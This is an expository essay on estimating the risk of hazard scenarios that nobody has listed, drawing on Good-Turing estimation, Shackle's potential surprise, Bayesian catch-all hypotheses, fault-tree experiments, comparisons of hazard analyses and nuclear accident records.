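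This gives a record with no bugs some value as evidence. Even when no bugs have been found, some paths have been seen only once, and the tester can watch their number fall relative to the number of inputs. Some members of the Lewis review group reasoned similarly when they looked for precursors of unlisted reactor accidents. But they had a few hundred reactor-years to examine, whereas Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day.

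Developers of automated vehicles also need to know when they have seen enough traffic scenarios. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues point out that a new type can always turn up. In a thesis on StreetWise, a project that collects such scenarios, Celin used expert knowledge and estimators from biology to estimate how many classes exist and how complete the project's database was. The National Academies report a more speculative use by Alon Orlitsky and his students, who tried to predict the number of terrorist incidents in different types of cities.

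Knowing the total probability of the missing scenarios may not make them affordable to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that discovering enough dangerous situations may cost too much if they have a "heavy tail", meaning that very many rare ones add up to a large share of the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 such situations, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per trip, and that each trip involves at most one. Together they affect 10% of trips. After 10,000 trips, the developer will have met about 950 of them, and the rest will still affect about 9% of trips. The Good-Turing estimate would also be about 9%, because about 905 situations would have appeared exactly once in those trips, so the developer could correctly conclude that most of the problem remained.

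### Types, time and severity

The estimate depends on how the analyst sorts observations into types. If the plant's manager uses only "mechanical", "electrical" and "human error", each type will have many incidents and the estimated chance of a new type will be zero. If the manager treats every incident as its own type, because no two happen at the same time to the same people, the estimate will be 100%.

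Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with real data. They estimate what share of the situations a machine learning system will meet have too few examples in its data. In 1,533 short recordings from sensors worn by two people, they first distinguished 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor produced 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement produced 78. The share with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good-Turing framework, but they calculate these results by setting each type's probability to its share of the sample, which gives any type that never appeared a probability of zero.

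There is no single correct way to sort incidents into types, but the analyst should at least choose the types before looking at the result and keep them fixed. It would be reasonable to group incidents by the safety measure they call for, because existing measures might then not stop an incident of a new type.

The formula also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging distribution. Some fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by using earlier findings to choose the next inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk, because the chance of finding a particular error grows during the test. A tester who relied on them could stop a test that needed to be orders of magnitude longer. For vehicles, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation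 in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that a software update or a changing environment can invalidate the assumption of a constant failure rate. Likewise, if the chemical plant starts making a new product, its old log may be of little use for predicting the next incident.

Dependence between observations can instead make the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a hypothetical program in which the 100th input reaches a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the three inputs that reach at least one such element, which gives 3%. In tests on real programs, their estimator's typical error was one-fifth as large. A plant could do the same by counting a storm that causes ten new kinds of failure as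 one surprise instead of ten.

None of these corrections can be used to estimate how severe the next new type of scenario will be. Pal and colleagues propose a version of their measure that multiplies each type's probability by a severity weight. In their example, the weight is 0.2 for walking and 1.0 for a fall, and they have more than 100 recordings of each. Nobody can choose such a weight for a type that has never appeared and has not been described.

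The plant's manager could estimate the severity of future surprises from past ones. If the log covers 20 years, the plant has five incidents a year, of which about 0.6 will be of a new type. Suppose that one of the 23 known types killed someone the first time it occurred. If future surprises are like past ones, the plant can expect a fatal surprise about once in 38 years. This estimate is better than leaving the consequence blank, but it rests on a single death and on incidents that the plant survived, so it leaves out any explosion that would destroy the plant.

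## Can the residual category bear a probability at all?

Past surprises can suggest a number for the scenarios nobody has identified, but it is disputed whether this number can be a probability. Probabilities must add up to 1 over a complete list, but analysts add a residual category because they can't complete the list. Kaplan saw no problem with this. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability could not be applied to an incomplete list, and from the 1940s he developed a different measure of uncertainty.

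### Probability as a measure of ignorance

Kaplan and Garrick call probability "the science of handling the lack of data", so for them a shortage of data is a reason to use it. They explain a probability of 0.632 as the degree of confidence someone has, when about to draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, that the number will be 632 or less. They take as an axiom that people can compare any two uncertain statements, so an analyst can compare any meaningful statement with a draw from the basket.

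Suppose a museum is sending a painting to an exhibition by lorry, and the registrar has listed three things that could damage it. She can bet either that something not on the list will damage the painting or that she will draw a winning coupon from a basket of 1,000. If 500 coupons win, she prefers to bet on the coupons, and if none do, she prefers to bet on the painting. At some number in between, perhaps five, she has no preference, and her probability for the residual category is then 0.5%.

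Anyone can settle this bet afterwards by comparing the cause of the damage with her list. This is the best argument for Kaplan's side, because it shows that "something unlisted damages the painting" is a well-defined event even though nobody can describe the causes in advance.

Kaplan adds that the evidence should determine the probability through Bayes' theorem, which he regards as the definition of logic. If five of the museum's last 1,000 shipments suffered damage of a kind nobody had listed, that record is evidence for a probability of about 0.5%. Kaplan knew of rival theories of uncertainty, but didn't think the traditional ideas had any deficiencies.

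Even real evidence from past shipments rarely settles the probability of unexpected damage, because the estimate depends on which shipments one counts. One registrar might count all 1,000, five of which arrived with unexpected damage, and get 0.5%. Another might count only the 40 that contained paintings on wood, two of which arrived with such damage, and get 5%.

### Shackle's potential surprise

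Shackle agreed that a list needs a "residual hypothesis" for everything the decision-maker has not thought of, but he called it an "insidious fallacy" to think this alone solves the problem. Derbyshire, who wants risk analysts to adopt Shackle's theory, explains why. Someone who uses probabilities must divide a total of 1 and decide how much to reserve for possibilities they can't describe. If they reserve too little, each new possibility takes probability away from the known ones.

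Shackle's alternative is to ask how surprised the decision-maker would be if an outcome occurred, given how the world looks now. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means that the outcome seems perfectly possible and 10 that it seems impossible. The registrar's answers might look like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Potential surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident damages the painting | 2% | 3 |
| Leaking roof damages it | 1% | 4 |
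| Rough handling damages it | 0.5% | 5 |
| Something else damages it | 0.5% | 5 |
| No damage | 96% | 0 |

The last column doesn't have to add up to anything. Several outcomes can have a potential surprise of 0, and a combined outcome is only as surprising as its least surprising member:

$$y(A \text{ or } B) = \min\{y(A),\, y(B)\}$$

A conservator now tells the registrar that hours of vibration can loosen old paint. The registrar would hardly be surprised if this happened, so she adds it to the list with a potential surprise of 1 and leaves the ratings of the other causes unchanged. If she uses probabilities instead and considers vibration 3% likely, that is six times the probability she had reserved for all unlisted causes, so she has to lower the probability of at least one listed cause. Derbyshire warns that analysts who have to do this may lower the probability of a very harmful scenario,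 which policymakers might then ignore.

For rare accidents, this problem is smaller than it looks. The registrar can take the 3% from "no damage", which falls from 96% to 93%, and leave the traffic accident at 2%. The accident's share falls only if the painting has already arrived damaged. It then drops from 2 parts in 4 to 2 parts in 7, as it should, because there is now another good explanation for the damage.

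The registrar can also underestimate the residual category on Shackle's scale. Vibration belonged to "something else" before she knew about it, so by the minimum rule "something else" should have had a potential surprise of at most 1. Shackle's measure has the advantage that this mistake doesn't affect the other lines.

A measure that isn't additive also can't show how risks accumulate, and a risk analyst would want to know whether a system has one unlisted weakness or a hundred. If there are 100 unlisted causes, each with a potential surprise of 5, the outcome "at least one of them occurs" also has a potential surprise of 5. If the causes are independent and each instead has a probability of 0.05%, the chance of at least one is about 5%.

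### Derbyshire's case for using it

Shackle's theory also includes a decision rule. For each option, the decision-maker identifies the most striking gain and the most striking loss, judged by both size and how surprising each would be. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considers investing 5,000 dollars. The most striking loss is 10,000 dollars, with a potential surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is 25,000 dollars, with a potential surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur compares this pair with the pairs for other investments.

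This rule focuses on extreme outcomes and gives the residual category no obvious role. "Something else happens" has no stated gain or loss, so it can't be one of the two striking outcomes. Potential surprise therefore doesn't supply the missing consequence either.

Derbyshire's stronger argument rests on what Shackle called crucial experiments, which are decisions that permanently change what can happen next. When a central bank regulates one kind of risk, for example, financial institutions look for ways around the rules, and the risk reappears elsewhere in a different form. Acting on a risk analysis could therefore make a complete list of scenarios incomplete. It may also change how often surprises occur, which is a problem for anyone who estimates future surprises from past ones.

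Derbyshire's main example is the British government's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government modelled the spread of the virus before ordering a strict quarantine, and the models underestimated the rate of transmission. He cites an estimate that acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and argues that considering the worst case might have led the government to order a quarantine immediately. But rapid spread was a known scenario, and the modellers got its numbers wrong. The example supports paying attention to extremes, but it isn't evidence about scenarios nobody has identified.

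Derbyshire recommends using potential surprise alongside existing methods, through scenario planning, in which groups write contrasting accounts of the future, as Royal Dutch Shell did in the 1970s and 1980s. In a randomised trial published in 2025, he and his co-workers asked some participants for "extreme, yet still probable" values of the factors in a scenario and others for surprising values. Those asked for surprising values went further from the ordinary. Derbyshire says the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory, but it suggests that asking about surprise can widen a range that people would otherwise make too narrow.

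### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers who use Bayes' theorem to weigh scientific theories have a similar problem. They can list the theories they know and add a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. But to update their beliefs on new evidence, they need to know how likely that evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and nobody can work out what an undescribed theory predicts.

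Suppose the painting arrives with an odd spiral crack. Before seeing it, the registrar gave rough handling a probability of 50%, dry air 40% and the catch-all 10%. Rough handling produces such a crack 2% of the time and dry air 1% of the time. If $q$ is the chance of the crack under the catch-all, the probability of rough handling is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.1\,q}$$

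The probability of rough handling is 71% if $q$ is 0 and 9% if $q$ is 1. The probability of the catch-all ranges from 0 to 88%. Only the comparison between the two described causes does not depend on $q$, since rough handling is always 2.5 times as likely as dry air. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore suggested comparing described theories only with each other. This may be enough for choosing between theories, but a risk analyst also needs to know the total risk.

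Leaving out the catch-all is worse. Derbyshire describes an example from Feduzi and Runde in which someone believes an urn contains only red and black balls, then draws a yellow one. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem can never raise, so she has to start again with a new list of colours and new probabilities.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Someone who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones:

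$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

If red was twice as likely as black, it stays twice as likely after some probability is moved from both to yellow. This seems reasonable when the new possibility is unrelated to the difference between the old ones.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that discovering a new scenario often should change the relative probabilities of the known ones. In the clinic's vaccine delivery, the analyst put the chance of failure at 3% for the van and 5% for the refrigerator before learning that ice packs can freeze the vials. If only the van carries ice packs, the analyst should now be more suspicious of the van relative to the refrigerator, but reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio at 3 to 5. New risk scenarios often have this effect because they usually involve a particular part of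 the system.

The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, or how much to reserve for the next one. In a 2017 sequel, Karni and Vierø let the decision-maker have a degree of belief in encountering a consequence she can't describe. So a formal theory can include a number for the residual category, but the decision-maker still has to supply it.

### Stating the strength of the knowledge

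The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven and his colleagues accept probabilities but don't think they are enough on their own. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) includes the triplet $(C', Q, K)$ among its examples of risk descriptions, where $C'$ is the specified consequences, $Q$ is a measure of uncertainty, typically probability, and $K$ is the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of its strength.

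Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, point out that two probabilities can be equal even though one depends on plentiful data and the other on guesswork. They call the knowledge weak if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
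- Experts disagree.
- Nobody understands the phenomena well, or the models predict poorly.

Knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate; otherwise it is medium. The analyst should also check how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For example, an analyst who assumes that leaking gas ignites at once can recalculate the expected deaths with a 30-second delay.

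By these criteria, knowledge about the residual category is almost always weak, because people can't understand phenomena that nobody has described. The label "weak" would stop a reader from treating the registrar's 0.5% like a 0.5% chance in a draw from a basket of coupons, but it would rarely help to distinguish one residual category from another.

Flage and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that "probability is perfect", which they attribute to the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. The three accept that people struggle to state precise probabilities, but they blame the measurement methods and want to improve them. Another critic, Roger Cooke, objects that alternatives to probability, such as possibility theory, lack an operational definition, meaning that nobody can say what a person commits to by stating a "degree of possibility" of 0.7. The same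 objection applies to a potential surprise of 3, whereas a probability of 0.3 has a clear meaning in terms of bets or coupons.

Flage and colleagues think probability may be enough if the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. Usually, though, an analyst gives the number to someone else, who can't see what it depends on. Flage and colleagues see problems with giving a range instead of a single number, since the analyst then has to choose two somewhat arbitrary numbers. When knowledge is poor, they generally recommend an exact probability together with a description of the knowledge behind it.

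Kaplan could reply that his format already shows weak knowledge, because an analyst who knows little would draw a wide curve over the possible frequencies. The curve does show the uncertainty the analyst has recognised, but it also depends on assumptions. If the analyst wrongly assumes that next year's shipments will resemble the last 1,000, even a wide curve could miss the true frequency.

### Is "completeness uncertainty" obsolete?

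Torbjørn Bjerga, Aven and Roger Flage apply this approach to missing scenarios in "Completeness Uncertainty", a chapter of Aven and Zio's *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* (2018). Their title is a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses in connection with risks that a model leaves out. Like Kaplan and Garrick, they complete the list with an "other" category, so they call the term "essentially obsolete" and argue that analysts should treat omissions as model uncertainty.

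Their example is a Norwegian fjord where a rockslide could send a wave towards a hamlet of 50 people. The model predicts two deaths if the warning system works and 40 if it fails. The model error is $M = G - Z$, where $G$ is the number of deaths the model predicts and $Z$ is the actual number. Suppose the warning works and two people die as predicted, but the wave also kills ten fishermen whom the model left out. Then $M = 2 - 12 = -10$.

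Bjerga and colleagues use this error to decide what to add to the model. They include fishermen, who are very unlikely to be in the fjord at the wrong moment, because as many as 30 could die. They leave rain and snow under "other" because they expect these to add at most one death. To allow for undersea landslides, they start the model with a wave instead of a rockslide, which also covers waves whose causes nobody has considered.

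This works well for omissions that somebody can name. Bjerga and colleagues could estimate the error for the fishermen because they knew how many boats might be there. They can't do the same for a danger nobody has thought of, and calling it model uncertainty doesn't make it easier to estimate. Even the broader starting point has limits, because a wave from an unexpected place might reach the hamlet sooner, and the prediction of two deaths would then be too low even if the warning system worked.

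### What people write beside "other"

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted by Routledge in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people judge what is missing from a list. They showed participants a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and one for all other problems, and asked them to estimate how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw the tree without three of the named branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have assigned the failures from those branches to "other".

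The table gives the average answers of non-mechanics, in failures per 100. The last row shows what "other" should have received, judging by the answers for the full tree.

| Branch | Full tree | Without starter, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
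| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| *What "other" should be* | *8* | *47* | *61* |

In the first shortened tree, "other" should have risen by 39 failures but rose by only 6. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "other" still rose only about half as much as it should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. How an analyst divides a list can therefore change the probabilities experts give, even if the list covers the same scenarios.

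In later experiments, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, put a missing cause under one of the remaining branches (such as a faulty starter under "battery"), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes is a widespread problem, and that uncertainty about where causes belong can make it worse.

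In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a more general explanation, called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description $A$ has a certain amount of support $s(A)$ in a person's mind, and the person's probability for $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

A vague description usually has less support than a list of its parts. For example, "all other problems" includes a broken starter but doesn't bring one to mind.

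The car experiment fits this well. If each branch's support equals its percentage in the full tree, battery, fuel and engine total 53. When only these three appeared, "other" received 14%, which corresponds to a support of about 9. Its support in the full tree was 8, so the three missing branches, worth 39, added only about 1. The percentage for "other" rose from 8 to 14 mainly because fewer branches appeared alongside it.

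Derbyshire cites this bias as a reason to prefer potential surprise. But someone who doesn't think of the starter may also be surprised when it fails, so changing the scale wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. The experiments show that an expert's direct estimate for "other" is likely to be too low, especially just after the expert has read a long and convincing list.

Asking experts to break "other" into parts before estimating it should help, but it can raise the estimate too much. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a random death in the United States was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%, but the separate answers for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. This was closer to the truth, since more than nine in ten deaths were natural. Breaking up unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%, which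 was further from the truth. The separate answers for natural and unnatural causes added up to 126%.

It is therefore safer to start with how often similar lists have missed something, and to use the experts' ideas to adjust that figure. An analyst can also test the experts by hiding some known scenarios from the list and seeing how much probability they add to "other". If they add only half of what they should, the analyst has reason to increase the experts' estimate for the real list. The correction may still be too small, because somebody has already thought of the hidden scenarios.

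## How much do real hazard analyses miss?

One way to find gaps in a hazard analysis is to have a second team analyse the same system independently and see which real hazards only that team lists. Another is to compare the analysis with actual incidents.

### Two lists for the same system

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two FMEAs carried out in 2009 by teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the main steps in the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, so each team found about a third of the failures the other found.

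*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. Five others, matched by profession, used HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA. Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's work.

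The SWIFT group listed 61 hazards, 33 of which had no counterpart on the HFMEA list. The HFMEA group listed 72, of which 42 had no counterpart on the SWIFT list. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 hazards that it wanted to analyse further. None of these fully matched a SWIFT hazard, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. The HFMEA session lasted six hours and the SWIFT session two, which may explain why HFMEA found more, but the HFMEA group still missed more than half of the hazards on the SWIFT list.

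In engineering, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two companies competing for a British defence contract. Midway through the assessment, the companies had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. A different auditor made each comparison, so some of the increase in overlap may be due to looser matching. The companies also disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 shared hazards. Two of these were rated negligible by one company and catastrophic by the other, although differences between the designs explained some of the disagreements.

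Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21% higher than those using fault trees. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively, which may account for part of the advantage. When engineers applied both FMEA and STPA to a car's collision avoidance system, they found hazards with each method that they had missed with the other.

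| System | Lists compared | Hazards on each list | On both lists | Share of all listed hazards found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital antibiotics | Two FMEA teams | 50 and 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Warfarin service | SWIFT and HFMEA | 61 and 72 | About 23 | 21% |
| Car collision avoidance | FMEA and STPA | 21 and 22 | 13 | 43% |
| Defence equipment, midway | Two companies | 45 and 33 | 22 | 39% |
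| Defence equipment, at the end | Two companies | 40 and 41 | 35 | 76% |

The figure of 23 for the warfarin service counts each partial match as half a match. Matching depends partly on judgement, and the two researchers who compared these lists agreed only moderately at first.

The most favourable result comes from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that had pairs of equally expert teams carry out HAZOPs of the same unit at several sites. The paired teams' findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy ran these experiments itself and gives the figures for HAZOPs done under good conditions, so they probably show the method at its best.

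### Estimating what both lists missed

With two overlapping lists, an analyst can also estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch has tags. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about half of the population.

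For hazards, the first list plays the part of the tagged animals. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For the warfarin service this gives $61 \times 72 / 22.75$, or about 193. Potts and colleagues used a version that corrects for small samples and got 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different hazards, so roughly 80 are on neither list. But the estimate rises to about 258 if only full matches count, and falls to about 150 if every partial match counts as a full one.

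The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. In practice, some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 200 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team will list about 60 hazards, of which about 34 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of $60 \times 60 / 34$, or about 106, when the true number is 250. By this estimate, about 20 hazards are on neither list, but the actual number is about 164.

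More generally, if hazard $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of being on the first list and $q_i$ of being on the second, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i \, \sum_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i q_i}$$

When the same hazards are easy for both teams to find, the denominator is larger than it would be under independence, and the estimate is too low. The estimate can be too high if the two methods are good at finding different kinds of hazard, as FMEA and STPA may be. But teams usually share much of their training, documents and experience, so underestimates are more likely.

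Hazards that neither group could find don't affect the estimate. At the warfarin service, the shared diagram covered only work under the service's control. Earlier investigations had shown that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but both groups listed little about these moves. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, even though staff took blood samples. A third group with the same diagram might well have missed the same hazards.

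The consultancy's HAZOP figures show how much the share of scenarios missed by both teams depends on independence. If each team independently misses 5% of the major scenarios, both will miss only $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%, of them. But if neither team knows about a particular chemical reaction, both will miss any scenario that depends on it, and their lists will still agree closely.

### Comparing lists with incidents

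Incidents provide a way to test an analysis without relying on a second team to imagine what it missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers could compare an analysis with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but often compare methods with each other instead. Hospitals are a useful exception because they record many small incidents.

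For the two antibiotics, Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents in the trust's database. The FMEA teams had listed 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, and seven were doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most common type of incident in the database. All 22 incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, so the teams could have learned about them from the trust's records.

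In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) made a similar comparison for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. A team of seven spent about 30 hours in total on an FMEA and listed 36 possible failures, which covered 25 of the 38 incidents reported over two years. The other 13 included six delays, three problems with appointment times and two required images that staff failed to take. The team had paid more attention to things people might do wrong than to things they might not do at all. Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite a study by Yang and others in which an FMEA of another form of radiotherapy missed 13 of 33 incidents.

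Together, these FMEAs had identified 58 of 93 incidents, or 62%. HAZOP did somewhat better in older research by Suokas, summarised by Caseley and colleagues, where it had identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports. HAZOP's guide word "no" might have prompted the hospital teams to consider the missed doses and images.

These percentages are shares of incidents, which may differ greatly from shares of risk. The radiotherapy incidents harmed nobody, and those missing from the list were mostly minor, so the list may cover more than two-thirds of the risk. But staff reported incidents voluntarily, so the records are incomplete, and two years without a serious accident can't show whether the list includes the worst scenarios.

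Analyses can also miss whole phases of operation. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, claim that most analyses in the process industries address less than 10% of the hazards during startup, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. They work for the same consultancy that reported the 80% overlap between HAZOP teams. Both claims can be true, because two teams that examine only normal operation can agree almost perfectly and still both miss the hazards of the other phases.

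### Three nuclear accidents

Serious accidents are too rare to calculate this kind of percentage, but the nuclear industry has good records of what analysts considered before an accident. Before the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, the Reactor Safety Study's analysts knew about large electrical fires but had not assigned them a likelihood.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The Reactor Safety Study had covered small losses of coolant, but not the poor diagnostic equipment that made the operators' mistake more likely.

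In 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant after an earthquake. According to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1*, the risk assessments required of individual Japanese plants covered internal events while the reactor was producing power, so tsunamis were outside their scope. The National Academies report that Japanese engineers had published a method in 2002 for assessing tsunamis, but it was deterministic, so it did not assign probabilities to waves of different heights. Plant operators had also begun to review their earthquake assumptions but had not finished by 2011.

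Japanese experts knew about tsunamis. Miyasaka, a former employee of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, describes a failure to apply existing knowledge about major tsunamis despite earlier warnings. Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, likewise attributes the accident to failures of planning and institutions as well as equipment.

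The standard method of nuclear risk assessment also left out other features of the Fukushima accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) explains that these assessments treated each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment. They neglected the effects of an earthquake or flood over a large area, and left out other sources of radiation, such as pools of spent fuel. At Fukushima, three reactors suffered core damage in the same accident. A list of scenarios that included a tsunami could still have been badly wrong about the consequences if it treated the reactors separately.

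Analysts had therefore known about the initiating event in all three accidents. They missed more of what followed, particularly when one event disabled several protections or left operators unsure what was happening.

### Predicted and observed core damage

Another test is to compare predicted accident rates with the actual one. Sornette and colleagues report that risk assessments for individual light water reactors, the most common type, usually give a core damage frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Even at the higher frequency, one would expect only 1 to 1.5 accidents. There had been three, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima counts separately.

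This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 and accidents are independent, the chance of at least three accidents is between 8% and 19%. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the chance is below 0.1%, so that frequency is much harder to defend as a world average.

Large releases of radioactivity fit the predictions less well. A typical estimate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year predicts 0.1 to 0.15 releases, but two have occurred, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least two would be 1% or less. But Chernobyl was not a light water reactor. Excluding it leaves one release, and the chance of at least one is between 10% and 14%, so the case against the estimates depends largely on whether Chernobyl should be counted.

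More generally, practitioners of probabilistic risk assessment don't consider an estimate for one plant valid for other countries and designs without considerable adjustment. The estimate for a new reactor in Finland, for example, is 2 in a million per reactor-year, or one-fiftieth of the highest typical figure. Practitioners also point out that plants have improved. Sornette and colleagues find that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, probably because of new safety measures.

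The first reply is convincing for Chernobyl but less so for Fukushima, which had light water reactors. The second is a good reason not to predict future accidents from the historical rate. But it is not a defense of the older risk assessments, since an improvement made after an accident often deals with something those assessments had left out or underestimated.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculated frequencies are too low because they cannot account for dependence between initiating events and a reactor's protections. "Cannot" seems too strong, because analysts can correct for a dependence they have recognised, as with the single float in the water tank. The argument is more convincing for dependences that nobody has noticed.

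Sornette and colleagues also compared financial losses from 99 nuclear incidents with a risk curve from the 1970s. They concluded that the curve underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. In their data, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. They suggest that failures cascade, each causing further damage, in ways that fault trees and event trees don't capture. But the data cover many kinds of nuclear facility and include lost production, so they don't measure exactly the same risk as the curve.

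The larger database in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) contains 174 accidents since 1946. Fukushima caused almost 60% of the total damage. A list of every accident except Fukushima would include more than 99% of the accidents but only about 40% of the damage. This is why the hospital figure of 62% can't be used as a general estimate of coverage.

### Never imagined, screened out or underestimated

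A hazard analysis can miss an accident because nobody imagined it, because the analysts imagined but excluded it, or because they listed it with too low a probability. These causes need different remedies. More brainstorming may reveal a scenario nobody has imagined, but it won't help with one the team has already dismissed.

*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives examples of all three from the chemical industry. A team may not know about a particular way for equipment to fail, or the rules of the study may exclude the accident. Teams also tend to dismiss scenarios that require several failures and those they have not experienced, especially at plants that have run safely for years. Baybutt worked for a consultancy and wrote partly to explain why an accident missing from an analysis doesn't prove negligence. His reasons are plausible, but he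 doesn't count how often each one applies. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) describes hazards that analysts left "undetected or unappreciated", but doesn't count the two separately.

There is better evidence that very few accidents involved hazards that nobody knew about. The US Chemical Safety Board studied 167 incidents involving dangerous chemical reactions, which killed 108 people over 21 years. According to *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a summary by the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, the information needed to prevent the incident was already public in over 90% of cases. This doesn't show whether each plant's analysts had seen the information, so they may still have been unable to imagine some of these accidents.

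The hospital studies had similar results. The antibiotic and lung radiotherapy FMEAs missed 22 incidents between them, and only one, a software fault, was of a kind that experts considered unpredictable. The other 21 were familiar problems such as missed doses and delays. The teams may have forgotten some and considered others too minor to include. Underestimated probabilities seem to have been less of a problem, because both studies suggest that the teams expected failures more often than staff reported them. Staff don't report every failure, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than this comparison implies.

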